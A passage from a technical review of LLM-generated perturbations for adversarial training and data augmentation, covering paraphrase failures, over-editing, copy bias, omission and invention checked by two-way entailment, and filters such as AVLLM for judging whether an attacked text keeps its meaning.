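### Easy edits in place of hard ones

Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-3.5 with the name and definition of one kind of paraphrase at a time. They tested ten kinds with five prompting methods, and people judged whether each of the 500 outputs contained the requested change. GPT-3.5 succeeded 82% of the time when asked to reorder words, 78% when asked for synonyms, and only 38% when asked to change subordination, which can produce sentences such as "Although the battery lasts all day, the screen scratches easily."

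About 40% of the outputs failed. Of those failures, 60% made a different kind of change from the one requested, most often an edit to single words, and 21.3% were identical to the original sentence. Only 17% of the failures changed the meaning, so a check on meaning would miss most of them.

The exact rates matter less than the pattern, because GPT-3.5 is a 2023 model and most outputs had a single annotator. GPT-3.5 made local edits easily but struggled with structural ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern at much lower success rates. Training it on people's rankings of successful paraphrases raised its overall success from 11% to 34%, so training can reduce some of the difficulty.

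The main problem is reduced coverage. If a researcher requested 1,000 synonym swaps and 1,000 changes of subordination, GPT-3.5's rates would yield about 780 real swaps and 380 real changes of subordination. Most of the other 620 texts requested as subordination changes would be copies of the seed or different edits. The trained model might then fail on sentences with an opening subordinate clause, although its designer believes it was trained on a thousand of them.

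Departures from instructions also distort comparisons between kinds of edit. The fidelity filter Xu and colleagues used doesn't check which edit the generator made, so their 11.75% success rate for syntax changes is the rate for the instruction "Change the syntactic structure of the sentence", whether or not GPT-3.5 changed the syntax. An unchanged sentence easily passes the filter but doesn't fool the target model, so a low success rate may mean the generator didn't make the edit.

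When the LLM returns a seed example unchanged, adversarial training usually discards the copy because it keeps only examples that the target model gets wrong. These copies therefore mainly waste compute. If the target already got the seed wrong, however, the copy is kept as a new adversarial example, and its only effect is to give the seed extra weight. Plain augmentation has no such filter, so every copy gives its seed extra weight.

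Edits of the right kind can still be too similar to each other. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that a generator with no memory between batches repeatedly produces its most probable outputs. *STILTS-NLI* (2026), which describes an interface to a data-processing program, reports that models asked for new examples occasionally repeated old ones.

### Editing too much, or too little

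It is hard to measure excess editing in ordinary prose, because nobody knows the smallest paraphrase that would have done the job. Computer code is easier. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working programs and asked models to fix them. The smallest repair is to undo the bug, so they could calculate the excess as

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C),$$

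where $C$ is the buggy program, $G$ the original correct one, $M$ the model's repair, and $d$ the share of tokens that differ between two programs. In one case a single changed line was enough, but GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, none of which the tests required.

Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the repairs also passed the tests slightly more often. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The instruction is easy to add and worth including in a prompt for perturbations, but two-thirds of the average excess remained. If a prompt allows two changed words, a program can similarly measure the excess by counting the words changed beyond two.

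Over-editing can produce training data that doesn't match the edits the model is supposed to withstand. If those are two-word edits, for example, a training set of complete rewrites contains none of them. Larger edits are also more likely to change the label.

Asking for the smallest possible edit can cause the opposite problem. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models short descriptions, such as a person's age and education, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the person earned over $50,000. Each model then had to change the description so that its own prediction would flip. On the income task, 97% of the edits flipped the prediction, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, the share fell to 36%, because most edits were too small to flip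 the prediction.

Editing these descriptions, which contain only two to four facts, is far simpler than rewriting a review, but the result still matters for PromptAttack, where a model writes sentences to fool itself. If models can't tell how large an edit must be to change their own answers, they can't reliably follow an instruction to make a small, successful one. Without a limit, the edits also clustered at the extremes. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough to flip its prediction, it chose the largest house with the most rooms in 46% of cases.

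### Errors on request

Chat models are trained mostly on correct, tidy text, so a request for typos conflicts with how they learned to write. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,012 instructions that conflict with such habits, half in English and half in Chinese. The eight types of instruction include requests for code without comments, deliberately wrong answers and text with deliberate errors. In one item, the model must explain why people stop at red lights in three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third.

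Judge models graded the answers. The benchmark's makers chose a judge and a prompt for each type of instruction, which raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98% on answers that human experts had scored. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | All types, English | Deliberate errors, English | Deliberate errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.66 | 88.37 | 74.42 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.72 | 83.72 | 81.40 |
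| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.55 | 78.29 | 68.22 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.16 | 83.72 | 72.87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.59 | 68.22 | 71.32 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.22 | 56.59 | 71.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.33 | 44.96 | 27.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.00 | 39.53 | 48.84 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 40.28 | 35.66 | 25.58 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 30.43 | 13.95 | 8.53 |

Models that reason before answering did much better. Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, but fifteenth on this one. The paper's explanation is "cognitive inertia", meaning that the models reproduce the conventions of their training data even when an instruction forbids them. Difficulty with counting is another possible explanation, and reasoning would help with that too. A model that writes four typos when asked for three is not reluctant to make errors, but the scores don't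 separate that mistake from returning clean text.

Each language has only 43 items on deliberate errors, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. But researchers who need many thousands of perturbations have a reason to choose small, fast models that don't reason, which are the kind that did worst.

Even a generator that makes errors may make the wrong ones. Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026), in *SWIM*, had models write school essays at a requested level of ability. They compared real low-scoring essays with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had only a prompt, and those of a model that they had fine-tuned on real essays:

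| | Real essays | Claude, prompted | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 |

Claude made 19 times as many capitalisation errors as the pupils and wrote sentences with half as many clauses. The fine-tuned model got the sentence structure roughly right but left out most of the errors. A classifier trained on Claude's version of weak writing would get many examples of missing capitals but few of the long, tangled sentences that weak writers produce. Including five real essays in the prompt helped only partly. For spelling and grammar, it raised the agreement between the requested level and an automatic scorer's rating from 0.31 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Imitating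 Mistakes in a Learning Companion AI Agent for Online Peer Learning* (2025) similarly found that a prompt can elicit grammatical errors, but that matching the level of a writer's sample remains difficult.

For simple typos, the easiest remedy is not to use a language model. A short program can misspell exactly two words every time.

Generators can also remove errors that were in the seed text. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026) describes the risk that models correcting learners' English rewrite more than necessary and lose the original structure. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 had trouble keeping to Twitter's informal language when it wrote new training examples. Training on tidied tweets prepares a model poorly for reading real ones.

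### Copying from demonstrations

Demonstrations are meant to show a kind of edit, but they also contain words, topics and sentence patterns that the generator can reuse. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes "copy bias", in which a model copies words from the demonstrations instead of learning the task. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) proposes reducing this bias by switching off some of the model's neurons.

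Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying a demonstration and following the rule give different answers. Each prompt uses invented word endings for four properties. For example, "-or" might mean big, "-um" one and "-nak" many. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the missing one, "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the closest demonstration writes "wug-or-um".

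Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the preference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. In OLMo-2-7B, the model whose training was tracked most closely, it took 336 to 630 billion tokens of training before the requested property influenced the answer more than the nearest demonstration did. The model only started to write the missing form correctly at about 3.6 trillion tokens.

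The mistake seen with made-up words could also occur in a prompt for perturbing product reviews. If the demonstrations show a paraphrase and a typo separately and the instruction asks for both together, a generator prone to copying may reproduce whichever demonstration looks closest to the seed. Testing a candidate generator on a few such combinations before using it is safer than relying on its size.

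Giving the model one demonstration may work worse than giving it none or several. In Meier and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 made the requested change in 55% of cases with one demonstration, 61% with none and 63% with five. They suggest that the model relied too heavily on the one example. For example, if the demonstration turned a verb into an adjective, the model might miss other ways of changing a word's class. With 100 outputs per method, the gap between 55% and 61% could be due to chance.

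Copied content does more harm in a large training set than in a single text, because the same few demonstrations often go into thousands of prompts. If many negative reviews copy the broken strap from a demonstration, a classifier may learn that the word "strap" signals a complaint. Do and colleagues checked whether their fine-tuned models had memorised essays by counting the runs of eight words that a generated essay shared with the training essays. For prompts without a source text, at most 0.12% of the runs matched, compared with 0.09% for real essays that the models hadn't seen. The same count would catch phrases of eight or more words copied from a demonstration, but not "It took the screen a week to scratch", which borrows only the pattern and a few words.

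Close imitation of real texts isn't always desirable. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* found that giving GPT-3.5 three demonstrations often produced more useful training data than giving it none, and brought its texts closer to the real ones. On two irony datasets, however, the data generated without demonstrations worked better.

### Carrying out the text

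When a seed is itself a question or a command, the generator may respond to it. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes the line "Do not solve the prompt translate it" in a prompt for translating mathematics problems. Customer questions and spam messages carry the same risk, since the generator may treat text such as "Reply now to claim your prize" as an instruction.

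Geng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering*, measured how often this happens in a related task that isn't adversarial training. To train a speech synthesiser to follow written directions, they had language models turn labels such as "sad, Sichuan accent" into full instructions. A faithful result would be "Speak sadly, with a Sichuan accent."

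They annotated 800 of the generated instructions, half from a free-form prompt and half from a prompt that fixed the speaker's viewpoint and the sentence pattern and required every label to appear. The table shows the percentage that had drifted from the labels, with invented examples.

| Type of drift | Example | Free-form | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line to speak, instead of a direction | "I can't believe he's gone." | 18.3 | 7.1 |
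| Speaking in character | "I'm an old man from Chengdu who has lost a friend." | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| A changed label | "Speak angrily, with a Sichuan accent." | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Total | | 40.4 | 15.4 |

The constraints cut each type by more than half. GPT-4o then scored the remaining instructions and voted on borderline ones, which reduced drift to about 5%. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the synthesiser on the results, and a Gemini model listened to the speech and judged whether it followed the instructions:

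| Training data | Estimated drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 34.5% |
| Free-form instructions | about 40% | 51.0% |
| Constrained, without the filter | about 15% | 48.9% |
| Constrained, with the filter | about 5% | 56.4% |

Accuracy did not rise steadily as drift fell, although the paper calls the pattern monotonic. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points when drift went from about 40% to about 15%, and rose only when the filter was added. Both constrained versions also include extra recordings with altered pitch, speed and volume, so drift is not the only difference between the settings. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the filter is the main difference. Accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filter, despite less data. The free-form instructions raised accuracy by 16.5 points despite their drift.

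The filter also kept only 61.5% of the candidates. If 15.4% of all candidates had drifted, and 5% of those kept had, about two-thirds of the discarded instructions were faithful.

Splitting the work into smaller steps can also reduce departures. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to merge poor training examples into better ones. They warn that merging in one step can omit content, add unsupported content or stray from the original task. Their program instead analyses the sources, writes a merged example, checks it against a list of criteria and adds a specific repair instruction for each criterion it fails. Compared with one-step merging, this raised average scores on five benchmarks from 45.6 to 52.2 for Mistral-7B and from 51.9 to 57.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. The checks cover missing content as well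 as departures from the task, so it is unclear how much fixing each problem contributed to the gain.

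## Dropped information and invented content

A rewrite can make the requested kind of edit and still lose a fact from the seed or gain a new one. Entailment, the relation behind NLI, gives a test for both. Let $s$ be the seed and $t$ the new text:

- If $t$ does not entail $s$, the new text lacks something that was in the seed. This is an omission.
- If $s$ does not entail $t$, the new text contains something that the seed doesn't support. This is invented content, or hallucination.

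If each text entails the other, they have the same content. If they contradict each other, both entailments fail, but the fault is altered meaning, not loss or addition. This is how the test sorts some rewrites of the battery review, "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily":

| Rewrite | Seed entails rewrite | Rewrite entails seed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You get a full day out of the battery, though it takes very little to scratch the screen." | yes | yes | same content |
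| "The battery lasts all day." | yes | no | omission |
| "The battery lasts all day and charges fast, but the screen scratches easily." | no | yes | invention |
| "The battery charges fast, but the screen scratches easily." | no | no | both |
| "The battery lasts all day, and the screen hardly ever scratches." | no | no | contradiction |

Annotators who look for hallucinations check only whether the source supports the rewrite. The guidelines in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) count new information as a hallucination if a reader couldn't deduce it from the source. Taken literally, this test would pass a rewrite that leaves out part of the source. The people who judged rewrites for *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) accepted reordered sentences and swapped words, but strongly penalised small factual changes and unsupported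 inferences.

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *RewriteLM*, ranked a model's rewrites automatically, using entailment in both directions between the original text and the rewrite. A rewrite scored 0 if an NLI model rated the entailment below 0.7 in either direction, or if the rewrite failed a check on length or amount of change.

NLI models apply the entailment test loosely to long passages. For Shu and colleagues' test set, people expanded 102 passages to about twice their original length, and the NLI model's average score for the source entailing the longer version was still 0.92. Some elaboration is repetition, but a passage can hardly double in length without new content. One of the paper's sample rewrites also contains invented content. The source names dairy, vegetables, grains, meat, and fats and sugars as food groups. The rewrite replaces fats and sugars with fruit, then calls chocolate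 "a fat and sugar food".

### The same error in different tasks

As with altered meaning, the harm depends on the label. The table shows what happens in four tasks if the procedure copies the seed's label to each rewrite.

| Task and label | Screen dropped | Fast charging added | "Screen" becomes "display" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment towards the screen: negative | no true label | right | right |
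| Sentiment towards the battery: positive | right | right | right |
| List what the reviewer praises: battery life | right | incomplete | right |
| Mark the words for the faulty part: "screen" | words missing | right | words missing |

The last column is a faithful paraphrase that passes the entailment test in both directions, but it invalidates the label in the last row. In extraction tasks, and in question answering where the answer must be a phrase from the passage, the label is a span of words in the text, often stored by position. A synonym can remove the span, and extra words earlier in the text can shift its position. The two-way test is therefore not strict enough for extraction, though it is stricter than necessary for sentiment classification.

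In NLI, the effect of dropping or adding information depends on whether the premise or the hypothesis changed, and the definition of entailment determines which labels remain correct. For example, if a new premise entails the old one, it also entails everything the old one did, so an entailment label still holds.

| Change | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content added to the premise | safe | safe | may change |
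| Content dropped from the premise | may change | may change | safe |
| Content added to the hypothesis | may change | safe | may change |
| Content dropped from the hypothesis | safe | may change | may change |

The battery review entails the hypothesis "The screen scratches easily." Adding a mention of fast charging to the review preserves the entailment, but removing the comment about the screen makes the pair neutral. Adding a claim to the hypothesis that the case is ugly also makes the pair neutral. The rule assumes strict entailment, and annotators' looser judgements will produce some exceptions.

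### Omitting and adding on purpose

Researchers also remove and insert words deliberately. In the first decades of text augmentation, programs did this at random. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (Sapkota, Raza and colleagues, 2025) says that random deletion is meant to make a model infer missing context, but that too much of it removes essential information. Random insertion can damage the grammar and add irrelevant content.

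A more careful method leaves out only words that the reader doesn't need. In *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*, Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023) worked with English descriptions of assembly code that a model translates into code. Programmers describe the same instruction in more or less detail, so the researchers replaced or left out words according to their part of speech. They treat an adjective such as "greater" in a comparison as essential, so it can be replaced but not left out. A noun can sometimes be left out, such as "register" in "the AX register", because programmers know that AX is a register.

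Averaged over three models, the omissions still lowered the semantic correctness of the generated code more than the substitutions did, by about 34% compared with 20%. Training on descriptions with missing words recovered up to 16%, and also improved results on the original descriptions by up to 4%. The models, which include CodeBERT and CodeT5+, are small by current standards, and a stronger model may fill in missing words more easily.

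In *Enhancing Coreference Resolution with LLM-driven Data Augmentation and Adversarial Filtering*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2025) added content instead. Coreference resolution is the task of finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, such as "Rome", "the city" and "its". GPT-4o-mini inserted adjectives before these expressions, so that "the city" might become "the picturesque city". If a coreference model still gave the right answer, GPT-4o-mini tried again. If the coreference model failed, three researchers reviewed the text.

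Most of these additions are inventions by the two-way test. An NLI model judged that the original sentence entailed 130 of the new versions, was neutral towards 194 and contradicted none. Kim and colleagues accepted the neutral versions, which is reasonable for this task because describing a city as picturesque doesn't change which city it is.

The reviewers were much harder to satisfy, accepting only 175 of 332 texts based on novels (the LitBank dataset) and 4,029 of 6,593 based on simpler English texts (PreCo). Some of the rejected insertions split a name, as in "Spinney picturesque Park". The NLI check covered 324 sentences, nearly as many as the novels yielded, so it probably included most of the ones the reviewers rejected, but an entailment test isn't designed to find misplaced adjectives.

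Adding the accepted texts to the original training data raised the standard coreference score on LitBank by 0.6 to 1.7 points for three versions of one model, and by 1.1 and 2.8 points for two other models. On PreCo, the gains were 0.3 and 0.5 points. LitBank scores varied by about 0.5 to 1 point between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

### Protecting the labelled words

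A researcher can tell the generator which words to leave unchanged, instead of checking afterwards whether a labelled span survived. In *Boundary-Aware LLM Augmentation for Low-Resource Event Argument Extraction*, Sun, Pergola and He (2026) tested this on event argument extraction, the task of finding who and what took part in an event. The label in this task is an exact span of text. Each event has a trigger, the word that signals it, and arguments, the words that fill its roles. In "The small, whitewashed chapel was the first Protestant church built in China", the trigger is "built" and "China" fills the role of place.

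They compared two edits that protect spans, separately and combined, with two methods that don't:

- *Argument replacement* changes the arguments and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. "China" becomes "Singapore", and the label changes with it.
- *Context rewriting* (their term is adjunction rewriting) keeps the trigger and the arguments word for word and rewrites the rest.
- *Synthesise and label*, an earlier method, asks the generator for a new sentence about a similar event, then has it extract the arguments.
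- *Annotation generation* has the generator label real sentences.

Argument replacement fails the entailment test, since a sentence about a church in Singapore does not entail the same sentence about a church in China. It still produces valid examples because the generator returns the new label along with the new sentence.

The target model, Flan-T5-base, was trained on 200 labelled events and four times as many generated by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows F1, which combines the share of extracted arguments that are correct with the share of true arguments that the model found. Only exact matches count, and each figure is the average of five runs.

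| Added data | GENEVA | ACE | PHEE | CASIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.15 | 48.47 | 69.78 | 46.50 |
| Argument replacement | 58.39 | 47.39 | 70.99 | 52.94 |
| Context rewriting | 55.33 | 52.81 | 69.80 | 51.18 |
| Both edits | 54.71 | 49.89 | 70.38 | 51.08 |
| Synthesise and label | 54.33 | 49.55 | 69.23 | 47.22 |
| Annotation generation | 44.92 | 40.91 | 62.63 | 44.30 |

GENEVA and ACE contain general text, PHEE contains medical text, and CASIE contains text about cybersecurity. The best span-protecting edit beat "synthesise and label" by 1.8 to 5.7 points. Replacement did worse than no augmentation on ACE, where the arguments are short and the role definitions are vague. Annotation generation did worst on every dataset, but this result isn't evidence about rewriting, because the method uses real sentences and takes only the labels from the model.

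Mask-then-Fill, a much simpler generator from 2022, did almost as well as GPT-4o-mini at rewriting the context, scoring within 1.1 points of it on all four datasets. It blanks out words outside the arguments and has a small fine-tuned T5 model fill the gaps. The program selects which words can change, so the model can't drop an argument.

#### How often the generator lost them

Researchers seldom count omissions and inventions separately in model-written training data. The closest figures here come from the program that Sun and colleagues used to discard faulty outputs, mainly those whose trigger or arguments didn't appear in the new sentence. For context rewriting, where the prompt told the generator to keep those words exactly, it discarded these shares:

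| Generator | GENEVA | ACE | PHEE | CASIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 5% | 34% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62% | 44% | 60% | 65% |

These figures overstate the rate of omission. They include outputs with broken formatting, and most of GPT-4o-mini's missing arguments came from differences in how the preprocessing split words. An argument replaced by a synonym also counts as missing. The rate on ACE is probably low because its arguments are short and therefore easier to copy. The program counts invented content only when it replaces a labelled word.

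It also misses changes in the relations between the words. One ACE sentence mentions rumours that WalMart plans to buy out a shipping company. After both edits, the DeepSeek model's version was about concern that an organisation might consider a buyout of WalMart, but the label still named WalMart as the buyer. The name and the trigger are both present, even though WalMart is now the target.

### Losing who did what

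*When Less is More* (2026) measures this kind of loss in context compression, which shortens a model's input to save computation. A compressor model turns each 256-token passage into a short list of vectors, and a decoder model tries to rebuild the passage from them. The researchers trained compressors with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters and asked questions about the rebuilt passages. Some questions were about claims that conflict with common knowledge, such as Einstein being born in France. Others were about details and relations, including who did what to whom.

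The table shows results with one vector for every four tokens. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the original and rebuilt texts share, with 1 as a perfect match. The other columns show the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the last column covers only the web-text part of the column before it.

| Compressor | BLEU | Unusual facts | Details and relations | Who did what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
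| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 83 | 82 | 87 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 0.97 | 71 | 64 | 62 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.94 | 84 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.97 | 74 | 69 | 66 |

The larger compressors shared more wording with the source but gave worse answers. The paper attributes this to their keeping the gist while replacing unusual facts with facts from their training and preserving relations between things less exactly. For example, "the doctor called the nurse" may become "the nurse called the doctor."

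The claim about the gist is doubtful, because accuracy on questions about a passage's main topic also fell, from 86% to 61% between the two Qwen models. That is a larger drop than for questions about who did what. The correct answers are exact phrases from the source, so a harmless paraphrase may count as an error. The questions also cover a harder set of passages than the BLEU scores do, because the researchers removed the passages that all the Qwen compressors rebuilt well. The accuracy figures therefore exaggerate how much would go wrong in ordinary text.

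BERTScore, which PromptAttack uses in its fidelity filter, stayed between 0.995 and 0.998 for all five Qwen compressors, while accuracy on details and relations ranged from 83% to 69%. A filter with a threshold of 0.92 would therefore rarely reject a rewrite for reversing a relation.

The finding that larger models do worse probably doesn't carry over to generation. A compressor must represent the source in a few vectors, while a generator has the whole seed in its prompt and can copy from it. *When Less is More* limits its conclusions to this kind of compression and notes that systems with a way to copy may behave differently. In editing, GPT-4o-mini kept far more of the protected words than the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which suggests the opposite trend.

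### Long documents

A generator that rewrites a long document has to reproduce everything it isn't supposed to change, and it can make an error in any sentence. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits in which the second reverses the first. For example, one instruction might tell the model to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the next to merge them again in order of date. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error.

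For each of 52 professional fields, a program parses both versions and compares their content. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score and tips 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but reordering the ingredients doesn't affect it. The table shows the average score out of 100 after one pair of edits and after ten.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
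|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

Even the best models of early 2026 lost 3% to 6% of the content in a single round trip. Errors were rarer in program code than in ordinary prose, and more common in larger documents. These tasks are harder than paraphrasing and their prompts included thousands of tokens of irrelevant material, and newer models probably lose less. The scores also don't separate omissions from inventions, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen when a model rewords a passage from a question-answering dataset.

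The errors also accumulate when a method uses one rewrite as the seed for the next. Sun and colleagues applied context rewriting to the output of argument replacement, and the combination scored below the better of the two single edits on all four of their datasets. With the DeepSeek model as generator, it lowered F1 on ACE from 48.47 to 40.76. Starting each rewrite from the original seed prevents this accumulation, though the results may be less varied.

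## Detecting and removing bad examples

A filter is a check that decides which generated texts may enter the training set. It can go wrong by accepting an invalid example or rejecting a valid one. Precision is the share of accepted examples that are valid, and recall is the share of valid examples that the filter accepts. A filter that accepts everything has perfect recall, and one that accepts only a few very easy texts may have perfect precision, so judging a filter requires both measures.

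### How selection concentrates errors

As in the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, keeping only the target model's failures concentrates the wrong labels, so adversarial training needs better filters than plain augmentation. The numbers below are also invented, but the scale is that of a real run:

- A generator writes 30,000 candidates. The intended label is wrong for 10% of them, which makes 3,000 mislabelled candidates and 27,000 valid ones.
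- The target model usually gives a mislabelled text its true label, so it disagrees with the intended label on 90% of them, or 2,700.
- It misclassifies 12% of the valid candidates, or 3,240.

The procedure keeps all 5,940 disagreements, and 45% of them are mislabelled. The same result in odds (mislabelled examples per valid one) shows what drives it:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.12}=\frac{1}{9}\times 7.5\approx 0.83$$

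The procedure is 7.5 times as likely to keep a mislabelled text as a valid one, and this factor grows as the target model improves. If retraining cuts the model's error rate on valid candidates from 12% to 4%, the factor rises to 22.5, and 71% of the kept examples are mislabelled. A filter that was good enough in the first round may therefore be too weak in the third.

A judge model also multiplies the odds that an example is mislabelled. If it passes 15% of mislabelled examples and 90% of valid ones, it multiplies those odds by one-sixth. Of the examples it kept, 1.8% would be mislabelled if it filtered all 30,000 candidates, but 12% would be if it filtered only the target model's failures. Precision on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to precision on adversarial text. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that two annotators each accepted at least 88%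 of the items that a language-model filter had kept, in samples of 50 per dataset. Those items came from knowledge bases, and the same filter would probably do worse on items found by searching for a model's mistakes.

### Cheap checks

The simplest filters compare the new text with its seed. This table shows invented rewrites that could defeat each check. The seed is the battery review, "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily", and the intended label is negative towards the screen.

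| Check | Bad rewrite it could pass | Good rewrite it could reject |
|---|---|---|
| At most two changed words | "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches rarely." | "You get a full day out of the battery, though it takes very little to scratch the screen." |
| Embedding similarity | "The battery lasts all day, but the screen never scratches." | "Great screen, if you collect scratches." |
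| NLI model, in both directions | A contradiction that the model misreads as a paraphrase | "The battery lasts all day, but the screen cracked within a week." |
| Judge model that labels the text | "Good luck scratching this screen." | "Great screen, if you collect scratches." |

Limiting how many words an attack may change removes few of the worst examples, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, found that 95% of TextFooler's valid examples on film reviews had changed no more than about 31% of the words. A cap at that level would remove few valid examples, but it would also let through bad ones from BAE. For example, BAE could change "I like this movie" to "I hate this movie", because its language model gives both words a high probability in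 that position.

Embedding similarity has the same weakness. Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often close, and in a long text a single word hardly changes the average. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the meaning had survived in successful attacks:

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average BERTScore | Success rate after people removed invalid texts (%) |
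|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6 | 95.1 | 11.7 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 96.0 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 87.6 | 94.7 | 29.0 |
| A2T | 80.1 | 95.7 | 45.2 |

BAE and A2T have almost the same BERTScore, but people accepted more than half of A2T's successful adversarial examples and about an eighth of BAE's. These rejection rates overstate the damage to a training set, because readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study still gave most of TextFooler's texts their original label.

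An NLI model can run the two-way entailment test from the previous section. The test catches omissions and invented details that similarity scores miss, but it also rejects harmless additions. If the target is itself an NLI classifier, a checker of similar size and training is likely to make the same mistakes. It may reject a hard but valid pair for the same reason that the target misclassified it.

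### A validity score with reasons

Zhou and colleagues built AVLLM, a checker that judges whether an attacked text keeps its original meaning and explains why. They first had GPT-4 compare 13,797 attacked texts with their originals and write, for each pair, a short analysis and a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning). They then fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to produce the same kind of analysis followed by a score. If an attack changes "best screen work" to "worst screen work", AVLLM explains that praise has become criticism and gives a 1. Changing "best" to "top" gets a 5. The written analysis lets a researcher check whether a low score reflects a real change of meaning.

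AVLLM can run inside the attack, scoring each candidate word before the attack sends the text to the target model. If the score is too low, the attack tries another word. The table gives results on film reviews, averaged over four attacks. USE is a sentence-embedding model, and GPT-4 classified which successful attacks were valid.

| Check | Attacks that succeed (%) | Valid successes (%) | Valid share of successes (%) | Seconds per success |
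|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's own limits | 86.2 | 25.6 | 30 | 2.9 |
| USE similarity at least 0.90 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 50 | 3.4 |
| USE similarity at least 0.95 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 74 | 7.3 |
| BERTScore at least 0.95 | 22.9 | 9.1 | 40 | 8.1 |
| AVLLM score at least 3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 72 | 34.1 |
| AVLLM score at least 4 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 81 | 64.9 |

A strict similarity threshold improves precision, but only by rejecting nearly everything. With the USE threshold at 0.95, the attacks found 3.5 valid examples per 100 reviews, compared with 25.6 without it. AVLLM with a threshold of 3 reached almost the same precision and found more valid examples than the unchecked attacks, because the search continued after each rejection. Filtering only after the search ends loses many more examples. When Zhou and colleagues scored the finished texts from TextFooler's attacks on BERT, only 16.0% of the attacks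 on film reviews still counted as successes at a threshold of 3. With the check inside the search, 58.0% did, on a different sample of reviews, but each success took about 12 times as much computing time.

The comparison favours AVLLM because GPT-4 both supplied its training scores and graded the results. AVLLM's scores matched people's exactly in 86% of cases and came within one point in 99%, but one point on a five-point scale can decide whether a text passes. A search that tries many words will also find some that AVLLM overrates. GPT-4 rejected 28% of the successful examples that had scored at least 3.

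The score measures meaning, so a rewrite in bad English can pass. With AVLLM in the loop, BAE changed "really wasn't worth seeing", a complaint about a show, to "almost wasn't needed seeing". The cracked-screen rewrite can fail because its meaning is new, even though its label is right.

### Judge models

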